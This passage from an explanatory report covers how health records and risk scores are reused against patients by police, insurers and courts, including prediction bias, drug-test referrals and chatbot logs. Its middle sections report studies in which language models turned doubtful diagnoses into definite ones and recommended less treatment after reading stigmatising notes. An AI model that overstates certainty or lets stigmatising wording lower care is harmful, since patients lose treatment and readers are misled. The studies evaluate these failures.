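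The best-known case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more are sicker. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7%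 to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The scores would have worked for an insurer that wanted to forecast its spending. They misled only when a hospital read them as a measure of who needed help. An insurer can make the reverse error by reading a score for medical need as a forecast of cost.

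Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information can make a model worse when its label is a proxy for the outcome of interest. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes to be arrested that often there. This assumes that the area itself has little effect on behaviour. The police are nevertheless more likely to arrest that person again, so including the neighbourhood makes a model trained on arrests better at predicting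 arrests and worse at predicting crime. In general, developers should leave a variable out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome.

They tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. Two models predicted future costs, one from 150 variables, including past costs and demographics, and the other from only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. This matters for the data brokers of the previous section, because a company that buys extra data to improve a health score may be making it worse without any way of noticing.

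Researchers have also looked for remedies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for picking the least biased label using a sample of about a thousand patients. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, adjusted the spending predictions that determine payments in Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65. Using data on 4.4 million people, they raised the amounts for minority groups without making the predictions less accurate overall.

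A doctor's diagnosis is usually a better label than cost, but it has the same weakness. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), researchers trained a model on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes and compared its scores with a measure of diabetes that also counted blood tests. The scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

Diagnoses can also decide who keeps a benefit. Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, is introducing work requirements from which "medically frail" adults are exempt, and states use algorithms to identify them. According to *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026), existing algorithms miss most adults with functional disabilities, and the gaps are worse for Native American, Black and rural enrollees. (NarxCare, a US score that estimates overdose risk from prescription records and that returns under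 policing, raises a similar question about what a prescription stands for.)

### Notes contain doubts and suspicions as well as facts

When a doctor writes "denies drug use", it means she asked and the patient said no. Doctors use "denies" for any negative answer, including answers about chest pain, but a police officer may read it as a suspect's denial. "Rule out opioid use disorder" sounds like a finding, but it means the doctor intends to check for the disorder.

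Software has become good at recognising plain negation but is still worse at recognising degrees of doubt. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) sorted 9,184 statements from 1,200 clinical documents into five levels of certainty. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 100 statements from each level. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

| Level of certainty | Typical wording | F1 score |
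|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "denies", "no evidence of" | 94.6 |
| Probable | "likely", "suspicious for" | 72.2 |
| Possible | "may", "cannot exclude" | 67.0 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 83.1 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 76.1 |

The results were worse when Gemini and two other models summarised the documents or rewrote them for patients. When the new text still mentioned a condition, the models kept its original level of certainty less than half the time, and they turned about two in five into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was still only 63%. These were cheaper models from 2025, so the strongest current ones may do better, and Du and colleagues estimate that about 18% of their own labels contain errors. Still, the models overstated certainty far more often than they understated it.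 An insurer that bought only a summary mentioning "opioid misuse" cannot check the original note, as a doctor could, and find the word "possible".

Errors also arise when software searches a long file for the passages relevant to a question. Stinard (2026) argues in *ClinicalBench* that common search systems treat "patient denies" and "patient has" as the same thing. His evidence should be treated with caution, because he designed both the test and the system that did best on it, and an audit found 56% of the automatically generated reference answers defective. Some of those defects illustrate his point, however, because the answer key for eight questions attributed to the patient a disease that the note recorded in the family history.

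High scores on older tests offer little reassurance. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) examined a test in which software reads a line from a patient's history and decides whether a second statement is true, false or undetermined. A simple program that never saw the patient's history got 63% right, compared with 33% for guessing. The doctors who wrote the false statements had often added a negation or said that something was normal, and the program learned to recognise these patterns.

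Some notes also contain judgements of the patient. A large study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) found stigmatising language in 43% to 59% of some common types of note. The rate was 0.72% in Sethi's hospital data, where researchers counted only words about addiction in intensive-care notes, so the rate depends greatly on the definition. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (2026) points out that clinicians copy such terms from one note to the next, so an outsider who finds "drug addict" in six notes may think that six doctors reached the same conclusion.

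In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how stigmatising wording in patient notes affects nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They invented case notes for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, and changed the tone while keeping the medical facts the same. In one version a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while in another he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" All nine models recommended less treatment when given the stigmatising versions, and a single stigmatising sentence was enough to shift their decisions. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

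The models also completed a questionnaire about each patient, including how likely the patient was to abuse drugs, exaggerate discomfort or manipulate staff. Overall attitude scores fell in every model and for every condition. Longer reasoning reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it, and having the models first rewrite the note neutrally worked less well. The experiment tested treatment decisions, so it does not show that a model would mislead police, but a system that screens notes for drug misuse would process the same kind of sentence.

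### Scores change what people do

A model's weights reflect how patients and doctors behaved before anyone used its scores. Suppose the midwife's phone calls work, and most of the women who scored above 0.20 do not become depressed. Their records will then show fewer cases than the model predicted. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it will give low scores to the women who most need a call.

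*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the data that Obermeyer's team released on the hospital programme and found that cost misclassified patients at quite different rates depending on whether they had enrolled. Enrolled patients may have cost more because nurses were watching them closely and arranging more care. If so, the decision to enrol a patient changed the number that the algorithm was built to predict.

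Punishing people on the basis of a score can make a wrong score look right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people in each of two groups use illegal drugs, and that police detect one user in ten in the first group. After a score labels the second group high-risk, officers search it more and detect three users in ten. Arrest rates are now 1% and 3%, so anyone who checks the score against arrests will conclude that it works. Patients may also change their answers. The clinic's program learned the weight for smoking from women who had little reason to lie to a midwife, but patients may answer differently once smoking raises their premiums. A later section discusses this problem.

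### Human judgement also errs

Doctors, police officers and underwriters also made mistakes before they had scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors removed only a small part of the hospital algorithm's bias when they decided whether to enrol many of the patients it flagged. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 26.9%. Spittal and colleagues found that the suicide models were no better than the older rating scales, so going back to the scales would gain nothing. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which human physicians also treated patients less aggressively after reading stigmatising notes.

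People also miss things that software finds. An addiction specialist rechecked 186 notes that were originally labelled harmless but that one of Sethi's models had flagged, and she judged that the model was right about 22 of them.

A model should be judged by comparing the decisions people would make with its score to those they would make without it, since its errors alone are not enough to condemn it. This comparison is hard to make fairly, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes several obstacles. Researchers often know the outcome only for people whom earlier decision-makers selected, as when doctors test only the patients they suspect are ill. Human decision-makers may use information that is missing from the data, or care about more than the outcome the model predicts. The decision itself can also change the outcome.

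A trial of the midwife's calls could deal with most of this. Clinics would randomly assign women to three groups and choose whom to call using the score in one group, the midwife's own judgement in another, and both in the third. The three groups would get the same number of calls. A year later, an interviewer who did not know which method had been used would assess every woman, including those nobody had phoned. The best method is the one that leaves the fewest women depressed. Adding a fourth group in which every woman gets a call would show whether choosing is worth the trouble.

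For an insurer, researchers could compare the score with the questions it already asks applicants, checking both against later claims and counting the healthy people each method overcharges. For police, they could give some investigators the original notes and others a model's summary, using closed cases in which independent evidence established what had happened, and count the innocent people each group suspected. However, closed cases include only people somebody had already suspected, so drug use or any other offence would be far more common among them than among patients in general. A good result would therefore not justify running the model on everybody's notes.

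## How medical information becomes evidence against patients

In most documented cases, the medical evidence against a patient was an existing record, usually a laboratory test, and nobody used a model to obtain it. The cases differ mainly in how the police got the record, which determines who could have refused to release it and whether the patient had a chance to object.

### Four ways police get records

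Compelled disclosure means handing over data because the law requires it. Medical information can be disclosed this way under mandatory reporting laws, subpoenas or search warrants. Mandatory reporting laws oblige doctors, nurses and some other professionals to report certain suspicions to an authority. Every US state requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, and most require reports of gunshot wounds. A subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony. Lawyers in a lawsuit, some government agencies and grand juries (panels of citizens who decide whether to bring serious criminal charges) can issue one, usually without a judge reading it first. For a search warrant, police must first persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Staff can also volunteer information, as when a nurse phones the police about something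 a patient mentioned.

HIPAA leaves all four routes open. Its Privacy Rule lists the disclosures a hospital may make without the patient's permission and sets conditions on most of them.

| Route | Who decides | Main condition under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Report of suspected child abuse | Staff, following state law | The recipient is an authority legally entitled to receive such reports |
| Tip that no law requires | Staff or hospital | A listed situation, such as a crime on the hospital's premises or a serious and imminent threat |
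| Agency's administrative subpoena | Agency official | The information is relevant to a legitimate inquiry, the request is reasonably narrow, and de-identified data would not do |
| Grand jury subpoena | In practice, a prosecutor | None beyond the terms of the subpoena |
| Search warrant or court order | Judge | The hospital releases only what the order covers |

Police may also ask, without paperwork, for a few details that help identify or find a suspect or missing person, such as an address, blood type or time of treatment, but not DNA. In a lawsuit, a lawyer's subpoena is enough if the lawyer shows reasonable efforts to notify the patient or to get a court order restricting how the records are used.

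HIPAA permits some disclosures to police but doesn't require them, so a hospital can refuse a detective's informal request without breaching the law. State law can be stricter. New York requires anyone who receives a demand for certain protected health information to try to notify the patients at least 30 days before complying (Dawson, 2026, *Texas Emerges as Focus of New Trump Administration Actions*). Separate federal rules restrict the use of addiction-treatment programmes' records against their patients, but these rules don't usually cover a urine test on a maternity ward. A patient whose hospital breaks the rules has few remedies. She cannot sue under HIPAA, and courts have generally refused to exclude evidence merely because a hospital violated it.

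The doctor has no general permission to send a detective the line about a friend's oxycodone in the invented note. But if state law treats drug use in pregnancy as child abuse, the doctor can report it to the child welfare agency. Many of these agencies are not bound by HIPAA, so they can then give the report to the police.

### From a drug test to a police cell

*Tens of Thousands of Mothers Were Flagged to Police*, published in February 2026 by the criminal-justice news organisation The Marshall Project, describes such a case in South Carolina. Ayanna Harris-Rashid had used legal CBD gummies and a hemp ointment for pain and nausea during her third pregnancy. CBD, a compound from the cannabis plant, does not make people high, but CBD products often contain a little THC, which does. When Harris-Rashid gave birth in March 2021, she and the baby tested positive for marijuana.

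The hospital's staff reported her to the state's Department of Social Services, which forwarded the report to the police. She was breastfeeding her son when an officer phoned to say she was wanted for felony child neglect. She turned herself in, and officers handcuffed her, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Her milk supply had dropped by the time she got out, and she could no longer breastfeed. The charge was eventually dropped.

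The agency sent the test result to the police, so they did not need a subpoena or a warrant. A positive result carried unusual legal weight in South Carolina, where the state's highest court had held in *Whitner v. State* (1997) that a viable fetus counts as a child under the child-endangerment law. But the test could not show which product she had used, or how much. This is a documented case of harm from the reuse of a hospital record, and no software had read the record or predicted anything.

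### How often hospitals' reports reach police

The Marshall Project's reporters spent a year investigating how often child welfare agencies refer cases of alleged substance use in pregnancy to police or prosecutors. They requested federal data, asked state agencies to verify the numbers and reviewed the policies of all 50 states. Over six years, agencies in 21 states referred at least 70,000 such cases. The true number is higher because some states' referrals are missing from the count. Alabama, for example, accepted at least 3,403 reports in that time, but nobody outside the state knows how many went to the police.

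In 13 states, agencies automatically share every such report with police. Oklahoma refers one case for every 24 births, the highest rate in the analysis, while Michigan sends police fewer than 1% of its reports. Many police forces simply file the reports, and the data do not show how many led to charges. In the 15 states that supplied data on outcomes, child welfare investigators found no abuse or neglect in about 22,000 of the referred cases, more than half. That figure does not measure how often the tests were wrong, since an agency may decide that a woman who did use drugs is looking after her baby well. Even so, police received thousands of accusations that the responsible agency had rejected, and some forces went on investigating.

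Drug tests mislead in two ways. A screening test can react to the wrong chemical. In Oklahoma, a hospital gave a woman an acid-reflux medicine during labour that made her test positive for methamphetamine, and sheriff's deputies took her two children. A test can also correctly detect a drug that the patient was entitled to take. Women have tested positive for the fentanyl in their epidurals and for methadone prescribed for their addiction. In Georgia, agencies declined to investigate more than 3,000 reports about prescribed medication between 2018 and 2024, but still referred them to police.

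A more precise laboratory test can show that a screen mistook another substance for a drug, but only the patient's medication record can show that the fentanyl in her sample came from her anaesthetist. The arithmetic from the previous section shows why a second test is worth doing. Suppose that 2% of women giving birth have used a drug, and that a hospital tests all of them with a screen that detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. Of 10,000 women, it flags 190 users and 294 others, so only 39% of the positive results are right. A confirmatory test that errs once in 200 would clear all but one or two of the 294. Without such a test, positive results often lead hospitals to accuse women who have done nothing wrong.

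Lieutenant Larry Williams of the police department in Loris, South Carolina, told The Marshall Project that at least half of the newborn reports his department receives involve false positives, prescribed medicines or legal hemp. The department declined to bring charges in six of its 11 cases in 2024. When officers are unsure, they often make the arrest because they prefer to "err on the side of the baby". Williams said his standard is whether the woman more likely than not committed the offence. An unconfirmed positive in the example above would not meet that standard. Yet The Marshall Project found that two South Carolina forces had arrested more than a dozen mothers on the test result alone, without interviewing them.

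Prosecutions are much rarer than referrals. Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), a count by an advocacy group and university researchers, found at least 412 prosecutions in the two years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. Alabama brought 192 of them and Oklahoma 112. All but 13 included an allegation of substance use in pregnancy, and nine included an allegation about abortion. Most of the charges, 378 of 441, did not require prosecutors to prove that the woman had harmed the fetus or baby. More than three-quarters of the defendants had low incomes.

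Of the 412 cases, 264 involved information supporting the prosecution that was obtained or disclosed in a medical setting, and 217 involved child welfare agencies. The 264 would include a woman who answered an officer's questions in her hospital bed, so the figure is not a count of leaked medical files. The cases were found through requests for help, outreach, media searches and public records, so some will have been missed. The sources were mainly court and police files, which contain allegations that may be untrue.

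The 70,000 referrals average about 23,000 every two years. Outside Alabama, whose referrals are unknown, there were 220 prosecutions in two years, or roughly one per hundred referrals. Both counts are incomplete and cover different states and periods, so the true ratio could be several times higher or lower.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2001

In the late 1980s, staff at a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, worked with police and the local prosecutor on a policy for pregnant patients who used cocaine. They tested the urine of patients who met any of nine criteria, such as having had no prenatal care, and handled the samples so that the results could be used as evidence. Police arrested women who tested positive, though the policy later let women avoid arrest by entering treatment. Ten of the women sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled on their case.

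In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a public hospital may not test patients to obtain evidence of a crime for the police without their consent or a warrant. The hospital relied on earlier cases that allowed warrantless searches for purposes other than ordinary policing, such as drug tests for railway workers after accidents. It argued that its real aim was to protect mothers and babies. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that the ultimate aim may have been to get women into treatment, but found that the immediate aim was to gather evidence and that police had helped run the policy day to day. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the women had given their urine to the hospital willingly, and that the Constitution does not stop someone from passing on what another person has entrusted to them.

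The justices' decision does not cover a private hospital that acts on its own, because the Constitution restrains governments. Justice Stevens wrote that hospital staff may have a duty to give the police evidence they come across in routine treatment. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, wrote that the decision did not cast doubt on child-abuse reporting laws, even when a prosecution is likely to follow.

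A hospital today can therefore test a woman for medical reasons and report the result to a child welfare agency, which sends it to the police, so the police get the same evidence as in Charleston. Dana Sussman of Pregnancy Justice told The Marshall Project that the agency acts as an agent of the police in such cases, and some lawyers think the 2001 ruling should apply to it. States can reply that the agency has its own purpose of deciding whether a baby is safe, and that it often closes the case without taking action. That reply is weaker in the 13 states that forward every report, because the agency there does not judge whether the police need it.

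### Should hospitals report drug use in pregnancy?

Supporters of reporting mothers' drug use point first to the risk to the baby. Some illegal drugs are associated with early birth and stillbirth, and some leave newborns in withdrawal. A newborn cannot ask for help, and after the family goes home it may be weeks before a professional sees the child again. According to HHS's annual figures, babies under one die from abuse and neglect at a higher rate than any other age group. A doctor who has known the mother for two days is poorly placed to judge whether her home is safe, whereas a caseworker can visit it and arrange treatment. Police may know of earlier violence at the address, and caseworkers sometimes need officers with them when they remove a child.

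Federal law partly reflects this reasoning. States that take certain federal child-protection grants must have health workers notify child welfare services about newborns affected by drugs, and must make a plan for each baby's care. But under the same statute, the notification does not define child abuse or require anyone to prosecute. Most of the argument above supports telling a caseworker, and it gives much less support to sending every report to the police.

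Laura Faherty and colleagues studied about 4.6 million births in eight states in a 2019 paper in JAMA Network Open. After states adopted punitive policies, such as treating drug use in pregnancy as child abuse, the odds that a newborn would have drug withdrawal were about a third higher than in states without such policies. The study found no such association for policies that only required reporting. States did not adopt these laws at random, so something else may explain part of the difference, but the study does not support the claim that punishment protects babies. A later section examines one likely explanation, that frightened women avoid care.

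Discretion about whom to test and report also allows unequal treatment. In a 1990 study of one Florida county, Ira Chasnoff and colleagues found that Black and white pregnant women tested positive at similar rates, but that health workers reported Black women about ten times as often. Testing everyone would treat patients more evenly, but it would also produce more false positives unless a second test followed. A state can also keep notifying child welfare authorities without requiring them to tell law enforcement. Illinois ended that requirement in 2024, and researchers could compare babies' health and women's use of prenatal care there before and after the change.

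### A federal rule that lasted a year

The end of the constitutional right to abortion raised a different worry, that police in a state that bans abortion might demand the records of a woman who had travelled to a state that allows it. In April 2024 HHS changed the Privacy Rule to prevent this. Hospitals and insurers could no longer disclose records for an investigation into the mere act of seeking, obtaining or providing reproductive care that was lawful where it took place. Police and others who requested records that might concern reproductive care had to sign a statement that they were not seeking them for such an investigation.

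HHS argued that patients who fear disclosure withhold information or avoid treatment, and that Congress had given it broad authority to set privacy standards. It maintained that doctors could still report child abuse and police could still investigate unlawful care.

Carmen Purl, a doctor who runs a clinic in Texas, sued, arguing that the rule obstructed her legal duty to report child abuse and cooperate with state investigations. Congress had specified that HIPAA must not limit state laws on reporting child abuse, and the rule required doctors to work out whether somebody else's treatment had been lawful before they could answer a request. In *Purl v. HHS* (June 2025), Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk agreed and struck down most of the rule nationwide. He also held that an agency could not create special protection for one politically contested kind of care without clear permission from Congress.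 The Trump administration did not appeal.

The older exceptions in the table apply again, and state shield laws such as New York's add some protection. A clinic could have cited the rule to refuse another state's request for the records of a woman who travelled for an abortion. Prosecutors accused most of the women in Pregnancy Justice's count of using drugs, and the rule would have done little for them.

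### Federal demands for gender-care records

The largest recent test of compelled disclosure concerns gender-affirming care for minors, which can include hormones and medicines that delay puberty. In mid-2025 the Justice Department sent more than 20 administrative subpoenas to doctors and hospitals. The Ninth Circuit's *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026) reproduces the department's demands to one online clinic. They covered staff files, billing, contacts with drug companies and the records of every patient prescribed these medicines, including the medical reason for each prescription.

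The subpoenas rely on HIPAA, the 1996 Act that also led to the Privacy Rule. The Act lets the Attorney General demand documents when investigating federal health-care offences. The department says it is investigating "misbranding", which includes promoting a drug with false or misleading information. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use. Federal drug law does not generally govern that choice, but it does govern how companies and others describe and promote drugs.

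Prosecutors have a reasonable argument for seeing some patient records, because they can hardly tell from a clinic's public statements alone whether it billed dishonestly or misled parents. The statute also bars using health information obtained this way against the patients themselves, unless the case concerns their own care or payment for it, or a court finds good cause. Patients' lawyers argue that the investigation is a pretext for ending lawful care, citing a 2025 memo in which then-Attorney General Pam Bondi set that goal.

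Federal trial judges mostly sided with the hospitals. The first, in Boston in September 2025, called the subpoena a "fishing expedition", Nate Raymond reported for Reuters. A judge in Philadelphia found that the government lacked authority to search a hospital's files for children's names and treatment, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Young Patients and Parents Ask Courts to Quash Department of Justice Subpoenas*. A judge in Pittsburgh detected "more than a whiff of ill-intent", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Again Fails in Bid for Info on Minors Receiving Gender Care* (2025). By May 2026 courts had blocked at least seven of the subpoenas, according to Dawson.

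The department then went to a court in Texas to enforce its subpoena against Rhode Island Hospital. Within hours, and without hearing from the hospital, the judge ordered it to comply. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blasts DOJ, Blocks Transgender Care Records Release* (2026) reported that a judge in Rhode Island blocked the same subpoena two weeks later and accused prosecutors of misleading both courts. The Texas judge still wanted the documents. The ACLU of Rhode Island described an interim arrangement in which the hospital would remove identifying details and the Texas court would lock the records in a safe, out of the department's reach, while the appeals continued.

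In May 2026, prosecutors in Texas turned to grand jury subpoenas, which HIPAA subjects to fewer conditions. They demanded six years of records, including patients' identities, from NYU Langone, a New York hospital. In June, Judge Katherine Polk Failla temporarily blocked the subpoenas and accused the Justice Department of using a criminal investigation to get what other judges had refused it (Neumeister, 2026, *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care*). In July, a California judge blocked similar demands for the identities of patients at a Stanford hospital, finding that they probably violated the Fifth Amendment (Law360, *DOJ Has 'Negligible Interest' In Trans Patient Info, Judge Says*).

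Two appeals courts reached different results in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit revived the subpoena to the online clinic by two votes to one. Judge Bea held that the government's public opposition to this care did not prove bad faith, because a president may direct prosecutors to use their legal powers in line with his policies. Judge Paez, dissenting, thought the trial judge had ample evidence of bad faith. The court sent the question of whether the subpoena was too broad back to the trial court. Twelve days later, the Second Circuit refused to let the department have the New York records while it appeals. Geidner (2026) noted that two of the three judges were Trump appointees and that none recorded a dissent. *NYC families get reprieve in fight over trans youths' medical records* (Heyward, 2026) explains that the order protects identifying and sensitive information.

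The First Circuit heard the Boston and Rhode Island cases on October 7. According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States*, the judges wondered what would happen if they and the appeals court that covers Texas reached opposite conclusions.

HIPAA already has a test for administrative subpoenas, whether de-identified records would be enough, and applying it could settle much of this dispute. An investigator checking how a clinic billed or what it told parents rarely needs children's names at the start, and could ask a judge for particular names later. Removing names reduces the risk, though some patients could still be identified by linking records. Harm to patients is so far mainly a fear, since the government says its targets are the providers. The effect on care is easier to see, as Dawson counts at least 40 institutions that cut back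 gender-affirming care after federal actions of several kinds, including these subpoenas.

### Chatbot logs and recorded visits

People now also describe their health to chatbots, where neither HIPAA nor the confidentiality that covers doctors and therapists applies. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post report, describes a teenage boy, identified in court papers as R.K.C., who asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The question and other intimate conversations became part of a court case.

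The Post's review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. According to TechSpot, lawyers and police can get the logs by searching a phone, by subpoena, through the exchange of documents in a lawsuit or from a report by the AI company. The Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*, says the count is low partly because neither police nor parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they collect. Not all 12 cases were about health, so they show that chatbot logs can become evidence but not how often this exposes medical information.

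Courts have begun to decide when chatbot logs are protected, mostly in disputes about legal advice. In a 2026 criminal case summarised by NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, a defendant named Heppner had used the chatbot Claude on his own initiative. The judge ruled that the exchanges were not confidential communications with a lawyer, partly because the provider's terms allowed disclosure in response to legal demands. A Michigan court gave more protection to ChatGPT material that a woman without a lawyer had used to prepare her own lawsuit. Neither decision would protect someone who had asked a chatbot about symptoms or drugs.

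ChatGPT's memory notes are weaker evidence than the conversations themselves, because they tend to record passing complaints as lasting traits. A prosecutor could present such a note as something the user had said.

Recordings of medical visits could also be used against patients, though for now this is only a fear. Clinics increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A typed note leaves out most of the conversation, but a recording keeps all of it, including the patient's exact words about a friend's pills and anything a relative in the room said. Police or a prosecutor could demand a recording in the same way as a note. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports a legal fight over one such recording, but in that case it was the patient, Gail Renee Raphael, who wanted it. A clinic that deletes the audio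 once the doctor has checked the note removes most of the risk, but it also destroys evidence that a patient like Raphael may need.

### What automated search would add

The women in The Marshall Project's report came to police attention through laboratory tests, which someone had to order and report. Software that reads medical notes could make both steps unnecessary. A hospital could search every pregnant patient's file for drug use, including past use that a urine test would not detect. It could also search for pregnancies that appear in one note but not the next, which might indicate a miscarriage or an abortion.

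Software that searches medical records for drug use would sometimes mistake a denial, past use or a relative's addiction for current use. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 5,000 pregnant patients in a year are using opioids without a prescription and have told a doctor so. Software that finds 90% of them and misreads 3% of the other files would flag 90 patients correctly and 147 wrongly. A nurse who reread each passage could catch most of these errors, but an automatic referral would send all 237 files to the police.

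Reporting laws were written with human observers in mind, and generally apply when a professional knows of abuse or has reason to suspect it. If a program flags a file that no doctor has read closely, it is unclear whether the hospital now has reason to suspect abuse. A cautious hospital may decide that it does, because its staff can face penalties for failing to report but are usually protected when they report in good faith. Ferguson might limit a public hospital's ability to run such a program to help the police, but the women in that case had given urine for a test designed to incriminate them, whereas the program would search notes that already exist. A court could treat that search as a new intrusion or as the hospital looking through its own files.

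The same software could protect patients if hospitals ran it before making a report. It would search the woman's file for an epidural, a methadone prescription or a medicine known to cause false positives on the screening test, and show the passage to whoever was about to report her. This requires no prediction about the patient, and a nurse can check the result in a minute. Such a check might have prevented many of Georgia's 3,000 reports about prescribed medication.

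## Health data in policing and immigration enforcement

Governments in the United States hold health-related data on tens of millions of people in databases that police or immigration officers can search, though no hospital is known to scan every patient's notes for the police. Some of these databases contain only records, such as filled prescriptions and home addresses, while others also contain scores that software computes from the records. Most people in the databases have given the police no reason to suspect them.

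### Prescription databases and opioid scores

Nearly every US state runs a prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP), a database of the opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Pharmacies report who received each drug, who prescribed it and how much they dispensed. Most states require doctors to check the database before they prescribe these drugs.

An entry records a sale but does not show who took the pills. The woman in the invented clinic note took a friend's oxycodone, so the database would contain nothing about her, and the friend would appear to have taken every tablet.

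The safety argument for these databases is strong. A doctor who sees a new patient in pain can't otherwise know that four other doctors prescribed the same drug last month. Drug overdoses killed 106,699 Americans in 2021, and most of the deaths involved an opioid, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* reports that when the data appear inside the doctor's own records system, doctors check them more often and sometimes prescribe fewer dangerous combinations, such as opioids with sedatives. The evidence on whether the databases reduce deaths is mixed, and their effect is limited because street drugs such as illicit fentanyl cause most overdose deaths.

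Many doctors and pharmacists see the data through NarxCare, a program that the company Bamboo Health sells. More than 20 states and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use it. It produces two kinds of inference:

- Narx Scores rank a patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other patients in the state's database.
- The Overdose Risk Score, from 000 to 999, comes from a logistic regression, the same method as the clinic's depression program. It has ten inputs, all from the prescription database, such as the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies and the total dose.

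The inputs to a Narx Score are proxies for risky use, and illness can raise them too. Elizabeth Amirault, who has several painful conditions, told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner in Indiana refused her opioids before a hip replacement because her Narx Score was too high (*Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*). She had seen several doctors because she needed several operations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that some practices dismissed patients because of prescription data, which could leave them with untreated pain.

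### Is the overdose score accurate?

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from the company's published description. They computed the same kinds of input from two large data sets and trained several types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. They also tried adding data on patients' neighbourhoods. Their main measure was precision (positive predictive value).

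| | Bamboo Health's model | Reconstruction, prescription data | Reconstruction, insurance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One Midwestern state's database | California's database, 2010–2023 | Private insurance claims, 2006–2022 |
| Outcome to predict | Death from accidental overdose | Treatment with a medicine for opioid addiction | Diagnosis of opioid-related harm |
| Patients with the outcome | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 9 |

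Bamboo Health reported a precision of 0.75, but the reconstructed models had precisions between 0.01 and 0.32 across the two data sets. In the Californian data, a precision of 0.01 would be no better than picking patients at random.

The company's figure could still be right, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their models predicted different outcomes from the company's, and California's data miss many people who receive methadone from addiction clinics. The company may also use undisclosed inputs or processing steps. Its figure may instead reflect data leakage, in which information about the outcome is included in the inputs and makes a model look better than it is. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because parts of the model are proprietary.

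Even if the precision of 0.75 is exactly right for the company's test data, it could be much lower in a real database. Bamboo Health trained its model on just over 5,000 people who had died and 500,000 who had not, so about one person in a hundred in the sample had died. If the company measured precision on a similar sample, its published figures imply that the model finds about 57% of the deaths and wrongly flags about 0.2% of everyone else. If only one patient in 2,000 in a real database died of an overdose in the following year, the same model would be correct for about 13% of the people it flagged.

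Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* answers common criticisms, though not this study. The company says the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose. It says the score compares the patient's prescriptions with those of people who did die, and is meant to prompt a closer look. It also says that clinicians should never refuse medication based on the score alone, and that customers receive the inputs and their weights. The advice on refusals is sensible, but a score from a model fitted to separate people who died from people who did not is hard to distinguish from a prediction, especially when it is labelled a risk score on screen.

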